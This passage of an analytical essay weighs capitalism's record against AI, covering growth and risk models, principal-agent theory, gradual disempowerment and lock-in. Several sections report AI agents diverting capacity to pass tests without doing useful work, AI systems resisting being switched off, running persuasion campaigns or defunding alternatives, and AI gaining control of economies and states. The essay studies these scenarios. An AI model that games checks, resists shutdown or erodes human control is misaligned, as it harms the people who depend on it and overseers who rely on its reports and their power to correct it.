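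Joe Hasell and Max Roser of Our World in Data had already replied to an earlier form of this objection, saying that historians' estimates of income do include food people grow for themselves. The economic historian Michail Moatsos avoided the exchange rates by pricing a basic basket of food, fuel and housing in each country. He estimated that 76% of people could not afford it in 1820, compared with 10% in 2018.

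That is strong evidence of progress over the past two centuries, but it doesn't refute the claim about the earlier ones. Colonial conquest and the enclosure of common land were well under way by 1820. If they had already made people poorer, a comparison that starts in 1820 makes everything that came after look better than it should. For Britain, though, the 1880s seem too late a date for when pay began to improve, since Allen's figures show it rising by the middle of the century. The 1880s fit the mortality record better.

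Hickel credits the progress to labour movements, socialist parties and decolonisation. He says in the university's announcement, *The expansion of capitalism led to a deterioration in human welfare* (2022), that these movements redistributed incomes and set up public services. The dates do coincide, but the late 19th century also brought the germ theory of disease and cheap American grain, and we can't rerun the period without one of these causes to measure its effect.

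### Income and happiness

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans in general had become no happier since the 1940s, despite growing much richer. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so they become little happier when everyone's income rises together.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reassessed the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that each doubling of income went with a similar gain in satisfaction at any income level. Satisfaction had also generally risen with growth, though they conceded that the United States was an exception. Easterlin and colleagues answered in 2010 that income and happiness move together in booms and slumps, but that over ten years or more, countries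 that grow faster do not gain more happiness.

If Stevenson and Wolfers' pattern holds in the invented economy, satisfaction would rise about two and a half times as much over 30 years on the AI path as on the slower one. On Easterlin's view, it would rise little on either path. Surveys may never settle which view is right, because a person who answers "seven out of ten" in 1950 and again in 2020 may mean something different by seven the second time.

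### Damage that fell and damage that didn't

Some pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls as it gets richer. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found this pattern for most of the air and water pollutants they studied in 1995. Pollution usually began to fall before income reached $8,000 a head in 1985 prices. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, because Simon Kuznets thought inequality followed a similar path. In the United States, according to the Environmental Protection Agency, combined emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled. Part of such a fall can come from importing goods whose production now pollutes other places.

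Global greenhouse gas emissions have not followed the curve. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, but the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put global emissions in 2024 at a record 57.7 billion tonnes and projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies. The intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, estimated in its 2019 global assessment that around a million species were at risk of extinction, many within decades.

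Smoke was easier to deal with because the people who suffered from it could see it and lived under the same government as the people who made it. It also clears within days once the fires go out. Carbon dioxide spreads across the whole world, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. A country with 1% of the world's population bears the whole cost of cutting its emissions but gets very roughly 1% of the benefit. No later increase in wealth or concern brings back extinct species.

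### Who did the repairing

Markets brought about some of the improvement in living standards. If Allen is right, wages recovered largely because profits paid for investment. Competition also made clothes, lighting and food far cheaper than any government had planned.

It is hard to find a case where profit alone dealt with a serious externality. Economic theory predicts this, since the firm doesn't pay for the damage. London built its great sewers after the stink of the Thames reached Parliament in the summer of 1858. Britain passed the Clean Air Act of 1956 in response to a smog that killed thousands in 1952. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and scientists now expect most of the layer to recover by about 2040. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol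 for cars.

The effects of unions and votes are harder to assess. Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833, before most working men could vote, and average wages were rising before unions had secure legal rights. So neither unions nor votes can explain why wages began to recover, though both may explain why workers later kept a good share of the gains and had time to enjoy them.

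The two kinds of repair also depend on each other. Manufacturers competing for profit cut the cost of solar power by about 90% during the 2010s, but they did so in a market that German and Chinese subsidies had done much to create. Cleaner technology, in turn, makes strict laws affordable.

A growing economy gives the public more money to repair the damage firms cause, but those firms can also use their larger profits to block the repair. Clarke notes that five oil companies spent €251 million from 2010 onwards lobbying the European Union to weaken climate legislation. Clarke thinks such lobbying helped to delay action on climate change until some of the damage was irreversible.

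### What the growth models assume

Economists have modelled Clarke's question mathematically. In Nancy Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), a society that could produce *y* with its dirtiest methods chooses a level of dirtiness *z* between 0 and 1. It then has *y* × *z* to consume and creates *y* × *z*^β of pollution. If β is 3, giving up 10% of output removes 27% of the pollution. A poor society badly needs the goods, so it chooses the dirtiest methods, and pollution rises in step with income. Past a certain income, it begins to clean up.

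Whether pollution then falls depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Economists usually assume that one more unit is worth C^(−γ) to someone who already consumes C, so a 1% rise in consumption is worth an amount proportional to C^(1−γ). The table applies this to the invented economy in year 30, treating all income as consumption.

| Value of 1% more consumption, compared with today | Slower path (income 181) | AI path (income 432) |
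|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 135% | 208% |
| γ = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| γ = 2 | 55% | 23% |

If γ is above 1, each percentage point of consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so they will give up a larger share of their consumption for clean air or safety. In Stokey's model, pollution then falls. If γ is below 1, pollution keeps rising even though the society is cleaning up.

Charles Jones applied the same idea to danger in *Life and Growth* (2016). In his main model, inventors can work on ordinary products or on ones that save lives. With γ above 1, an extra year of life gains value faster than extra consumption does, so research shifts towards safety and consumption grows more slowly than it otherwise could. In a second model, which he compares to Russian roulette, each new technology has a small chance of killing everybody. If γ is above 1, a society that weighs this risk sensibly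 eventually stops inventing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster growth makes humanity more or less likely to survive in the long run. The chance of catastrophe in a given year is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and δ̄ is a constant. A planner decides what fraction x of possible consumption people actually get, and the rest goes on safety. Danger rises with technology if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further gains on safety would become safer.

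The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger rises while people are poor and then falls as they become willing to pay for safety. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because only then does danger fall fast enough. If γ is exactly 1, danger still falls, but so slowly that a catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5 (a fairly standard value), growth of 2% and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this year. In their example, danger peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of survival. If technology jumped ahead by ten years overnight, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

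### Whether faster is safer

The jump helps because people skip ten dangerous years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger from existing technologies *state risk*, and a society faces less of it when it spends less time in a risky state. They call danger from introducing new technologies *transition risk*, and hurrying through the transition may not help.

In another invented case, a society has to pass through a range of technology that takes 100 years at 2% growth and about 41 years at 5%. At 2% growth the danger is 0.1% a year, and policy does not respond to it.

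| What the yearly danger depends on | Total risk at 2% growth | Total risk at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| The technology already in use | 9.5% | 4% |
| The speed of progress | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| The square of the speed of progress | 9.5% | 22% |

Running two experiments at once might be more than twice as dangerous as running one if, for example, the same few inspectors have to watch both. The last row would then apply. Good policy makes it more likely that faster progress is safer, but this result depends partly on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that a single safety effort can cover many dangers. That is reasonable for testing waste water for new diseases, which works however many laboratories are operating, but not for equipment that every laboratory needs.

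All of this assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which safety improves at its own pace, whatever happens to technology. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce the chance of survival from above zero to zero. In their 2024 model, the danger falls because a planner regulates ever more strictly, and growth helps by making strict regulation come sooner. The paper is therefore no argument against regulation, and a free-market optimist who cites its risk curve would have to accept severe rules.

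Real governments may not resemble the planner. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model made consumption the source of danger, when technology is the likelier one. The 2024 version does make danger depend on technology, and its authors think it escapes this criticism. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the earlier version, someone named Carl argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may go on doing so however rich they are. A high γ doesn't solve this problem, because each country could value safety enormously and still not dare to disarm first. Climate policy has stalled for a similar reason.

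In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and reduces risk, but above it people have to choose between higher consumption and lower risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies that choice for a single AI developer. Slowing down leaves the danger of each advance unchanged and adds months of exposure to existing models, so delay makes things worse unless somebody uses the time to improve safety. Gan's scenario starts from a forecasting group's example, in which developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The developer could instead put all its computing power into safety research for some months and then follow the original development path. Its computing power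 would have grown by then, so the same path would need a smaller share of it and the rest could go to further safety research. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

The 8% depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, the developer has to cut the danger of its final model 57-fold, and each halving takes 2.9 months of all its computing. The full reduction takes about 17 months, and the developer has at most 30 before a rival catches up. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. So γ is not enough to settle Clarke's question, because even people willing to give up almost anything for safety may find that not much of it is available yet.

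### Why the verdict is still open

Two centuries of evidence haven't settled whether capitalism is a good thing, partly because no society untouched by it exists for comparison. Countries that rejected capitalism still traded with capitalist countries, copied their machines and armed themselves against them. Divided Germany comes closest to an experiment. West Germany became much richer, and East Germany emitted far more sulphur dioxide per head. But East German planners also pursued measurable targets, and West Germany had strong unions, a welfare state and laws against pollution. The comparison favours a regulated market over central planning, but it doesn't show how either would compare with a society that pursued its targets less hard.

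The indicators also conflict. By most estimates, English workers in the 1860s were better paid than their grandparents, but their average life expectancy was about the same. Historians are still revising the wage figures for 1780.

Much of capitalism's damage hasn't happened yet. Someone judging British capitalism in 1900 would have seen that real wages had risen by 123% in 60 years, and could have concluded that the earlier pause in wage growth was worth it. She would not have counted carbon dioxide as a harm. The chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that more of it in the air would warm the planet, but he later wrote that people might enjoy the milder climate. Regular measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began only in 1958.

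Faster growth might bring an earlier verdict on AI. British output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. The invented economy would grow that much in 16 years on the slower path and in under seven on the AI path. If wages lag because capital takes time to accumulate, as in Allen's model, the lag might shrink in proportion, but if they lag because people need time to form unions, win elections and write laws, it might still last 60 years. After seven years of flat wages on the AI path, an assessor couldn't tell from the wage figures whether the lag was about to end or had only just begun.

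She could still judge particular harms much sooner. Sulphur dioxide, lead and damage to the ozone layer each took decades to fix, but in each case people knew the cause, had a measurement that the polluters didn't control, and could pass a law that worked before anyone had settled the argument about capitalism.

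## Where the comparison between capitalism and AI holds and fails

Laws against smoke pollution and leaded petrol worked because firms had to obey them. How much this should reassure us about AI depends on how closely AI systems resemble firms and on whether people could still enforce laws.

### What firms and AI systems have in common

Firms and AI systems both pursue proxies for what people value, and both can resist correction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. An AI system rewarded for a company's profits would have the same incentive to fight regulation, and it could also write a personalised letter to every voter.

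Shareholders delegate to managers, who delegate to staff. Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. Problems arise when the agent has different aims and the principal can't see everything the agent does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

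The comparison between capitalism and AI is weaker inside the organisation. A tobacco company's employees have children who may start smoking, and any employee can leak a memo to a newspaper. A company run by copies of one AI model may have no employees who would do that. But a developer could try to train the model to refuse unlawful orders. If the training worked, every copy would refuse, whereas a company can't expect all its human staff to do so.

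### Whether smarter agents cost their principals more

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson read Christiano's scenario as an agency problem and argued that the large literature on such problems contains nothing like the disaster Christiano described. An agent whose principal can't see everything may earn more than the job requires, which economists call an *agency rent*. The principal may also get less of what she wants. Hanson finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so people who do twice as much through agents would gain and lose about twice as much.

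Suppose people in the invented economy always lose a fifth of their income to agency problems. They keep 80 today. After 30 years, they would keep 145 on the slower path and 346 on the AI path. The AI path would leave them worse off than today only if the lost share rose from 20% to over 81%, and worse off than the slower path only if it rose to about two-thirds.

Economists have found many things that make it harder to get agents to serve the people they work for, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate. According to Hanson, they haven't found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses to the people they work for are usually modest. For example, he doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing stupid advisers.

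AI could still do badly on the factors that do matter. Its actions may be too fast and numerous to monitor, and copies of one model might coordinate easily. But copies are also easy to replace, and an agent with many rivals has less power to demand a rent. The literature therefore gives reasons to expect both higher and lower losses.

Principal-agent theory also has gaps when applied to AI. Economists seldom study a principal who is less intelligent than the agent. They usually assume that the principal knows which actions the agent can take and that somebody will enforce the contract. A child monarch, for example, might worry most about an adviser taking the throne, a possibility that few models of agency include. One could test this example by checking whether advisers deposed child monarchs more often than adult ones.

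In response to such complaints, Hanson said that every theory makes assumptions, and that people who think AI is different should build models to show it. That request is fair, but until they do, the literature is weak evidence about AI in either direction, because the losses in a situation economists haven't modelled could be small or large.

Whether Hanson's rule of proportion holds also depends on what people value. It holds in the first version of the invented society with four attributes, which loses the same share of its possible value however rich it becomes, but fails in the version where having none of one attribute is ruinous.

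Christiano answered that he didn't expect unusually large agency rents. He thinks AI will probably raise people's absolute wealth, much as a rising China makes Americans better off unless the two countries come into conflict. He worries that ordinary rents would enrich AI systems collectively. People would then have a smaller share of influence over the future, and might lose a later conflict over scarce resources. Hanson had mentioned that AI systems might eventually own most capital, but treated this as a separate and well-known concern. Christiano's answer makes the two concerns look much closer. Hanson's reading was understandable, though, because Christiano's original post says that people will be getting richer "for a while".

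So Hanson and Christiano could both be right, Hanson about each transaction and Christiano about the long-term effects. An employer who pays an AI agent slightly too much each year is still making a profit. Any harm depends on what the agent can do with the money.

### Whether prices can keep AI agents in line

Competition disciplines human agents to some extent, since a firm whose managers waste its money may lose business. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether prices could do something similar for AI. His model has four steps:

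1. A firm's owner installs an amount A of AI capacity and puts an AI agent in charge of it.
2. The agent splits A into useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b. In a software firm, b might go on passing tests without writing software that does what the firm needs.
3. The owner hires workers, who produce more when there is more useful AI work to combine with their own.
4. With probability q, a shared disaster destroys part of every firm's output. The more capacity AI agents divert across the whole economy, the higher q is.

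The agent chooses the split that maximises

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a disaster, and the second term is the proxy score. A larger ψ gives that score more weight. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before, and b₀ sets how quickly these additions shrink. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't directly control how it uses the capacity.

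Prices discourage agents from diverting useful AI work, but workers bear part of the cost. If agents everywhere divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which reduces the incentive to divert it. With one set of Pinter's illustrative values, halving useful AI work in every firm lowers output and wages by 13% and raises the profit from one more unit of useful work by 74%. If wages stayed the same, that profit would rise by 59%.

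If ψ is low enough, an economy can settle with no diversion. A flawed objective may therefore do no harm as long as useful work pays better than diversion.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. A disaster would reduce the firm's profit but not the agent's score, because the agent keeps the credit for passing a test whatever happens later. More diversion raises q and lowers m, so useful work counts for less and agents divert even more. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, which are levels of diversion at which agents divert as much as they expect others to. The other figures in the table follow from his formulas.

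| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a shared disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster (no diversion = 100) | 99 | 92 | 66 |

The firms, the AI agents and their objectives are identical in all three columns, and only expectations differ. The example is extreme, because a disaster destroys 99% of output, and Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move from one equilibrium to another.

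### Too much AI or too little

In this model, markets can lead firms to install too much AI. A firm deciding whether to buy more capacity takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. But when all firms buy more, wages rise and the restraint weakens. Agents then divert more, which raises the risk of disaster for everyone. In one of Pinter's examples, firms install 1 unit of capacity, although people would be best off with about 0.86.

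With two sectors, the market can install too little AI in one of them. Suppose customers want software and devices together, and AI agents divert 61% of capacity from useful work in software but only 0.25% in devices. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, and software agents move some capacity back to useful work. An extra unit of capacity in devices lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, while an extra unit in software raises it by 0.634. Device makers are not paid for improving behaviour in software, so they buy too little AI.

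This second result is less general. Pinter tried 27 combinations of reward weights, and adding capacity in devices raised welfare in 25 of them but lowered total diversion in only 14. The result disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other. A small charge on AI capacity in both sectors raised welfare in all 27 cases, whereas a charge on devices alone lowered it in the main example. If the real economy resembled the model, a government that couldn't tell the sectors apart might therefore do better with a uniform charge.

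Owners can also pay for hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. If all firms do so, useful output and wages rise, which partly undoes the effect. Pinter finds that moving a little money from AI capacity to such tests raises welfare, even where extra testing alone might not. An AI controller in charge of many firms gains when diversion lowers the wages they pay, but it also bears more of the shared risk.

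To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter collected twelve sets of estimates from AI systems labelled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, three from each. The estimates covered how strongly agents in 10,000 hypothetical software firms would favour the proxy score, how likely a shared disaster would be if they diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive it. The central estimates imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster over a year. In every case there is only one equilibrium, and shared risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

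These figures are weak evidence about real firms. The low diversion comes almost directly from the models' guesses, and the twelve answers aren't independent because they come from four similar kinds of system. The models also described 36 scenarios, two of which imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert.

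All wages and profits in the model go to people. An AI agent can waste capacity but can't save money or buy influence, so the model doesn't test Christiano's main concern. One variation shows how AI that behaves better by the owners' standards might still leave workers worse off. Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55% while keeping AI capacity fixed. Output rises by 5% and diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6%, because useful AI work has become more rewarding, but wages fall by 11%.

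### What happens when nobody needs people's work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the comparison with capitalism fails because of this dependence on work. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody has seen a modern society without this second kind of influence, so it is easy to overlook.

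In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving and left people other things to do. AI may be able to do those other things too. Money would then no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would produce for whoever received the money instead.

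Competition could lead to AI replacing human workers and oversight without anyone wanting it. Firms that kept close human oversight might be too slow to survive, and students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so an assessor could not conclude from ten years of rising pay that workers were safe.

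*Relative disempowerment* is when people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. *Absolute disempowerment* is when people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy, though entertainment might still be cheap.

States depend on people in a similar way. A government that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also needs police and soldiers to obey orders, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI produced most of the tax revenue and did most of the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

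The closest evidence comes from countries that live on oil and similar income, which political scientists call *rentier states*. A government that hardly taxes its citizens gives them less reason to take part in politics, and it can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues discuss these states only briefly and don't estimate how strong the effect is. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so such income need not destroy accountability where it already exists. Citizens of Qatar are rich but have little say over their government, which fits relative disempowerment better than absolute. All these states still need human officials and soldiers, so a state run by AI would be a more extreme case.

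Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could create and spread ideas without healthy human communities, and faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones. Their early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the harm was small.

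This part of the argument is probably the weakest, because people can own the AI systems that produce culture, and they can choose what to watch. If AI makes good writing cheap, even a poorly funded group could produce articles as engaging as its opponents'. But people's tastes partly come from what they have already seen, as in the invented town with the AI companion, so their choices are not a fully independent check.

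### How one failure leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the state would correct the economy, or that voters would correct the state. One institution's influence over another can do harm as easily as good, as the tobacco industry showed. Every institution faces similar pressure to adopt AI, so several may become less responsive at once. And using one institution to repair another can mean relying more heavily on the first.

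If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with taxes on AI firms, redistribution may solve the economic problem. But citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Giving voters more power over the state would help, unless AI-run media had already changed what they wanted.

### Replies to the argument

Many economists would reply that people can live on income other than wages. Suppose wages make up 60% of income in the invented economy today and on the slower path, but only 10% on the AI path after 30 years. Wages per head would be 60 today, 109 on the slower path and 43 on the AI path. A 17% tax on the AI path's other income would be enough to raise the income of people who own nothing to 109. People could also own shares and hire AI advisers to invest as skilfully as anyone.

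The paper answers that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. In the invented case, the tax would supply about 60% of what people without property lived on. The money exists, so the question is who has the power to decide how it is distributed. If people arranged wide ownership of shares while they still had bargaining power, they would depend less on a yearly decision by the government.

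Some critics add that people can lose power and keep their wealth, as some aristocrats did after industry overtook them. One author notes that officials still collect taxes in the British king's name, although he has little say in how the government spends them. Human shareholders could similarly end up owning firms on paper without directing them. A critic objected that the British monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and opponents overthrew James II. Later monarchs gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who refused.

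Another reply is that people can deal with these problems as they appear, because the process would be visible, leaders would want to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that would help, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. But people may have less power to respond by the time the indicators look alarming. Leaders might also accept a bargain that kept them rich for life and let AI take over afterwards. Even if they all wanted to cooperate, they would have to agree on how to share the benefits. Responding to problems as they appear is therefore a better plan while employers still need workers than later.

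If AI systems are well aligned, it might be good to let them govern, since they could be more competent and better motivated than politicians. One author asks whom they would be aligned *to*. Government AI aligned to the president could turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, while AI aligned to "the state" might leave officials approving decisions they no longer shape. The critic replies that people could see this coming and change the AI's goals, and that a state's official goals include protecting its citizens. That seems right for AI systems that faithfully accept correction, but it is unclear whether competing governments would wait for such systems before letting AI govern.

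Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, and that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also act on what they expect. A rumour can bring down a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of advanced AI could similarly cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and expects the future to branch or reverse more often than these accounts suggest.

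Capitalism's record supports Jedlička's objection, since organised opposition did much of the work of repairing its harms. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest mainly to explain why they might fail. But opposition can lose, and a frightened government might use AI to suppress it. The objection makes a gradual loss of human influence less certain, but doesn't show that people would keep that influence. Nobody seems to have a good plan for keeping it, either. Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete and plausible one. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes their argument and finds all the known options horrible.

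### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from capitalism | Does it depend on employers and states needing people? |
|---|---|
| Profit leaves out harm to other people | No |
| Measurements that polluters don't control reveal damage | No, provided somebody can still understand them |
| Laws and taxes can reduce the damage | Partly, because a state has to be willing to enforce them |
| Growth can pay for repairs | Partly, because those who want the repairs must control some of the money |
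| Strikes can win workers a share of the gains | Yes |
| Wages eventually catch up with output | Yes |

The lesson about wages is the least reliable. In Allen's account of industrial Britain, investment eventually raised wages because the new machines needed workers. If new capital can also do the workers' jobs, more investment need not raise wages. An optimist who expects wages to stall and then recover again has to explain which work would still need people, or how people would share in the profits.

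The lessons about measurement and unpriced harm are much safer to apply to AI. A data centre's smoke harms its neighbours whether or not they have jobs. Pinter's shared disaster is the same kind of externality, and a charge on AI capacity is similar to a pollution tax.

It is harder to say whether the comparison holds for votes. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many countries they receive generous pensions, partly because they vote. This suggests that people can keep political influence after employers stop needing them. But workers pay for those pensions, and they love some of the people who receive them and expect to be old themselves. No country has yet tried to maintain a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

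## Weighing the loss of influence over the long run

In a comment on a critique of Christiano's scenario, Rohin Shah wrote that he pictures a world where everyone alive leads a great life, and there is still love, honour and justice, but people have little control over the future. Daily life in that world is better than today's, yet Shah thought it would have lost more than 99% of the future's potential value. He said he had recently mentioned this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found the scenario convincing as one where daily life gets worse.

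If those six people are right, there is little to weigh, because the AI-optimised society is worse for the people living in it and probably for their descendants. Shah's version is harder to judge, because we have to weigh decades of better lives against a loss that falls mainly on people who don't exist yet. It seems closer to what Christiano meant, judging by his reply to Hanson.

### Where the 99% comes from

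Shah's figure relies on the *total view*, on which the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Suppose ten billion people could be alive at any one time for the next million years, each living for a century. That makes 100 trillion lives. If AI doubled the wellbeing of the ten billion people alive now, it would add the equivalent of ten billion lives. Losing 99% of the future's value would remove the equivalent of 99 trillion lives, nearly 10,000 times as many.

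On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is harmed by never existing. Most of the 100 trillion lives therefore don't count. Someone who holds this view and accepts Shah's picture would have almost no objection, but would object strongly if daily life got worse. So the disagreement between Shah and the other six matters most to people who care mainly about those alive now, and hardly at all to someone with the total view.

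Discounting future wellbeing also makes the loss smaller. At a rate of 2% a year, wellbeing that continues at today's level for ever is worth about as much as 50 undiscounted years of it, and everything after the first century accounts for only about seven of those years. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because pain hurts as much in 2126 as in 2026. They may still discount for the chance that nobody will be alive. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it can expect to last about 1,000 more years, not a million.

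Even on the total view, the 99% figure holds only if people would have used the future well. If they would have achieved only a tenth of what was possible, losing control forfeits at most that tenth. The figure also holds only if whatever AI systems do with the future is worth nothing, and whether that is true depends on their moral standing.

### What would stop people taking control back

People often lose influence and later regain it. Clarke suggests five mechanisms that might make the loss permanent. One is competition. A police chief may realise that her software lowers reported crime without lowering crime, but if she drops it, her figures get worse and her career suffers. Another is regulatory capture, where people who profit from a system use their influence to protect it. Clarke's example is Facebook, which knew about its problems with user data and misinformation in the 2016 American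 election, and spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. Both mechanisms are harder to overcome when it is unclear whether anything is wrong.

These mechanisms mostly cause delay. Dependency makes the eventual repair harder. Clarke asks what people would do if research suggested that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. They would probably look for changes to the grid and mistakes in the research rather than switch the power off, because the upheaval could itself lead to conflict. A country that relied on AI for most of its medical and legal work would also have closed many of its medical and law schools.

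*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this kind of dependency. People in the model keep their skills until AI passes a certain level of capability, then lose them suddenly, and recovering them takes longer than any institution plans ahead. Nobody has observed such a threshold, but there is some evidence that people lose skills. In one experiment the paper cites, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group in exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers, tested in the same experiment, largely avoided the loss. How dependent people become may therefore depend on how companies design the tools.

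The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems. A system rewarded for residents' sense of security would score worse if the council switched it off, so it has an incentive to prevent that. What it would do depends on how general it is and how far ahead it plans. An AI police service that only has to minimise complaints until midnight would gain nothing from a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system might run such a campaign, divide its opponents, or cut off funding for research into alternatives.

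Clarke thinks people's prospects are better if AI systems stay narrow. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on his post, doubted they would stay narrow, because long-term planning is so useful that firms, governments and armies will all want general systems. Shah commented that dependency and opposition were the main reasons he expected lock-in.

### Two precedents

Clarke looks for these mechanisms in history. In his account of the agricultural revolution, farming made life worse for thousands of years, with more epidemics, harder work and a poorer diet. But farmers could feed more people, so they outnumbered foragers and displaced them. After a few generations, farming communities couldn't go back, because they had too many people to feed and had lost many of their foraging skills.

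Specialists support part of this. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared skeletons with DNA in 2022 and found that early European farmers were about four centimetres shorter than their genes would predict, which suggests poorer health. But skeletons are hard to interpret, as Clarke acknowledges. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that an illness leaves marks on bone only if the person survives it for some time, so a skeleton with more signs of disease may belong to someone tougher. People could also abandon farming, at least partly. The archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in Britain largely gave up growing cereals some centuries after they started, and relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts until the Bronze Age. The population had fallen by then, which fits Clarke's point that population size made farming hard to leave.

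It is also unclear whether farming locked in something bad. Nearly everyone alive today depends on it, and on the total view even the early period may have been an improvement, because many more people were alive. The spread of farming is better evidence that competition can make a change hard to reverse than that such changes turn out badly in the long run.

The colonisation of New Zealand is a closer match for Christiano's scenario. Clarke attributes it to early gains from trade that made the danger ambiguous, to competition between tribes for guns, and to later British manipulation, confiscation and war. Historians would add disease and immigration. About 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand in 1840, but by 1858 there were about 59,000, slightly more than the number of Māori. The parties also understood the Treaty of Waitangi differently. The English text transferred sovereignty, while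 the Māori text gave the British a lesser power of government. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up sovereignty.

This makes the precedent more worrying in one way, because a group that multiplies quickly can overturn an agreement without at first breaking it. AI systems can be copied much faster than settlers could arrive. But in 1998 the Crown apologised to Ngāi Tahu, the largest Māori tribe in the South Island, and agreed a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what the tribe had lost. The Māori could appeal to ideas of justice and law that many of the colonists' descendants shared. People who had lost control to AI systems could hope for something similar only if the systems cared about such appeals.

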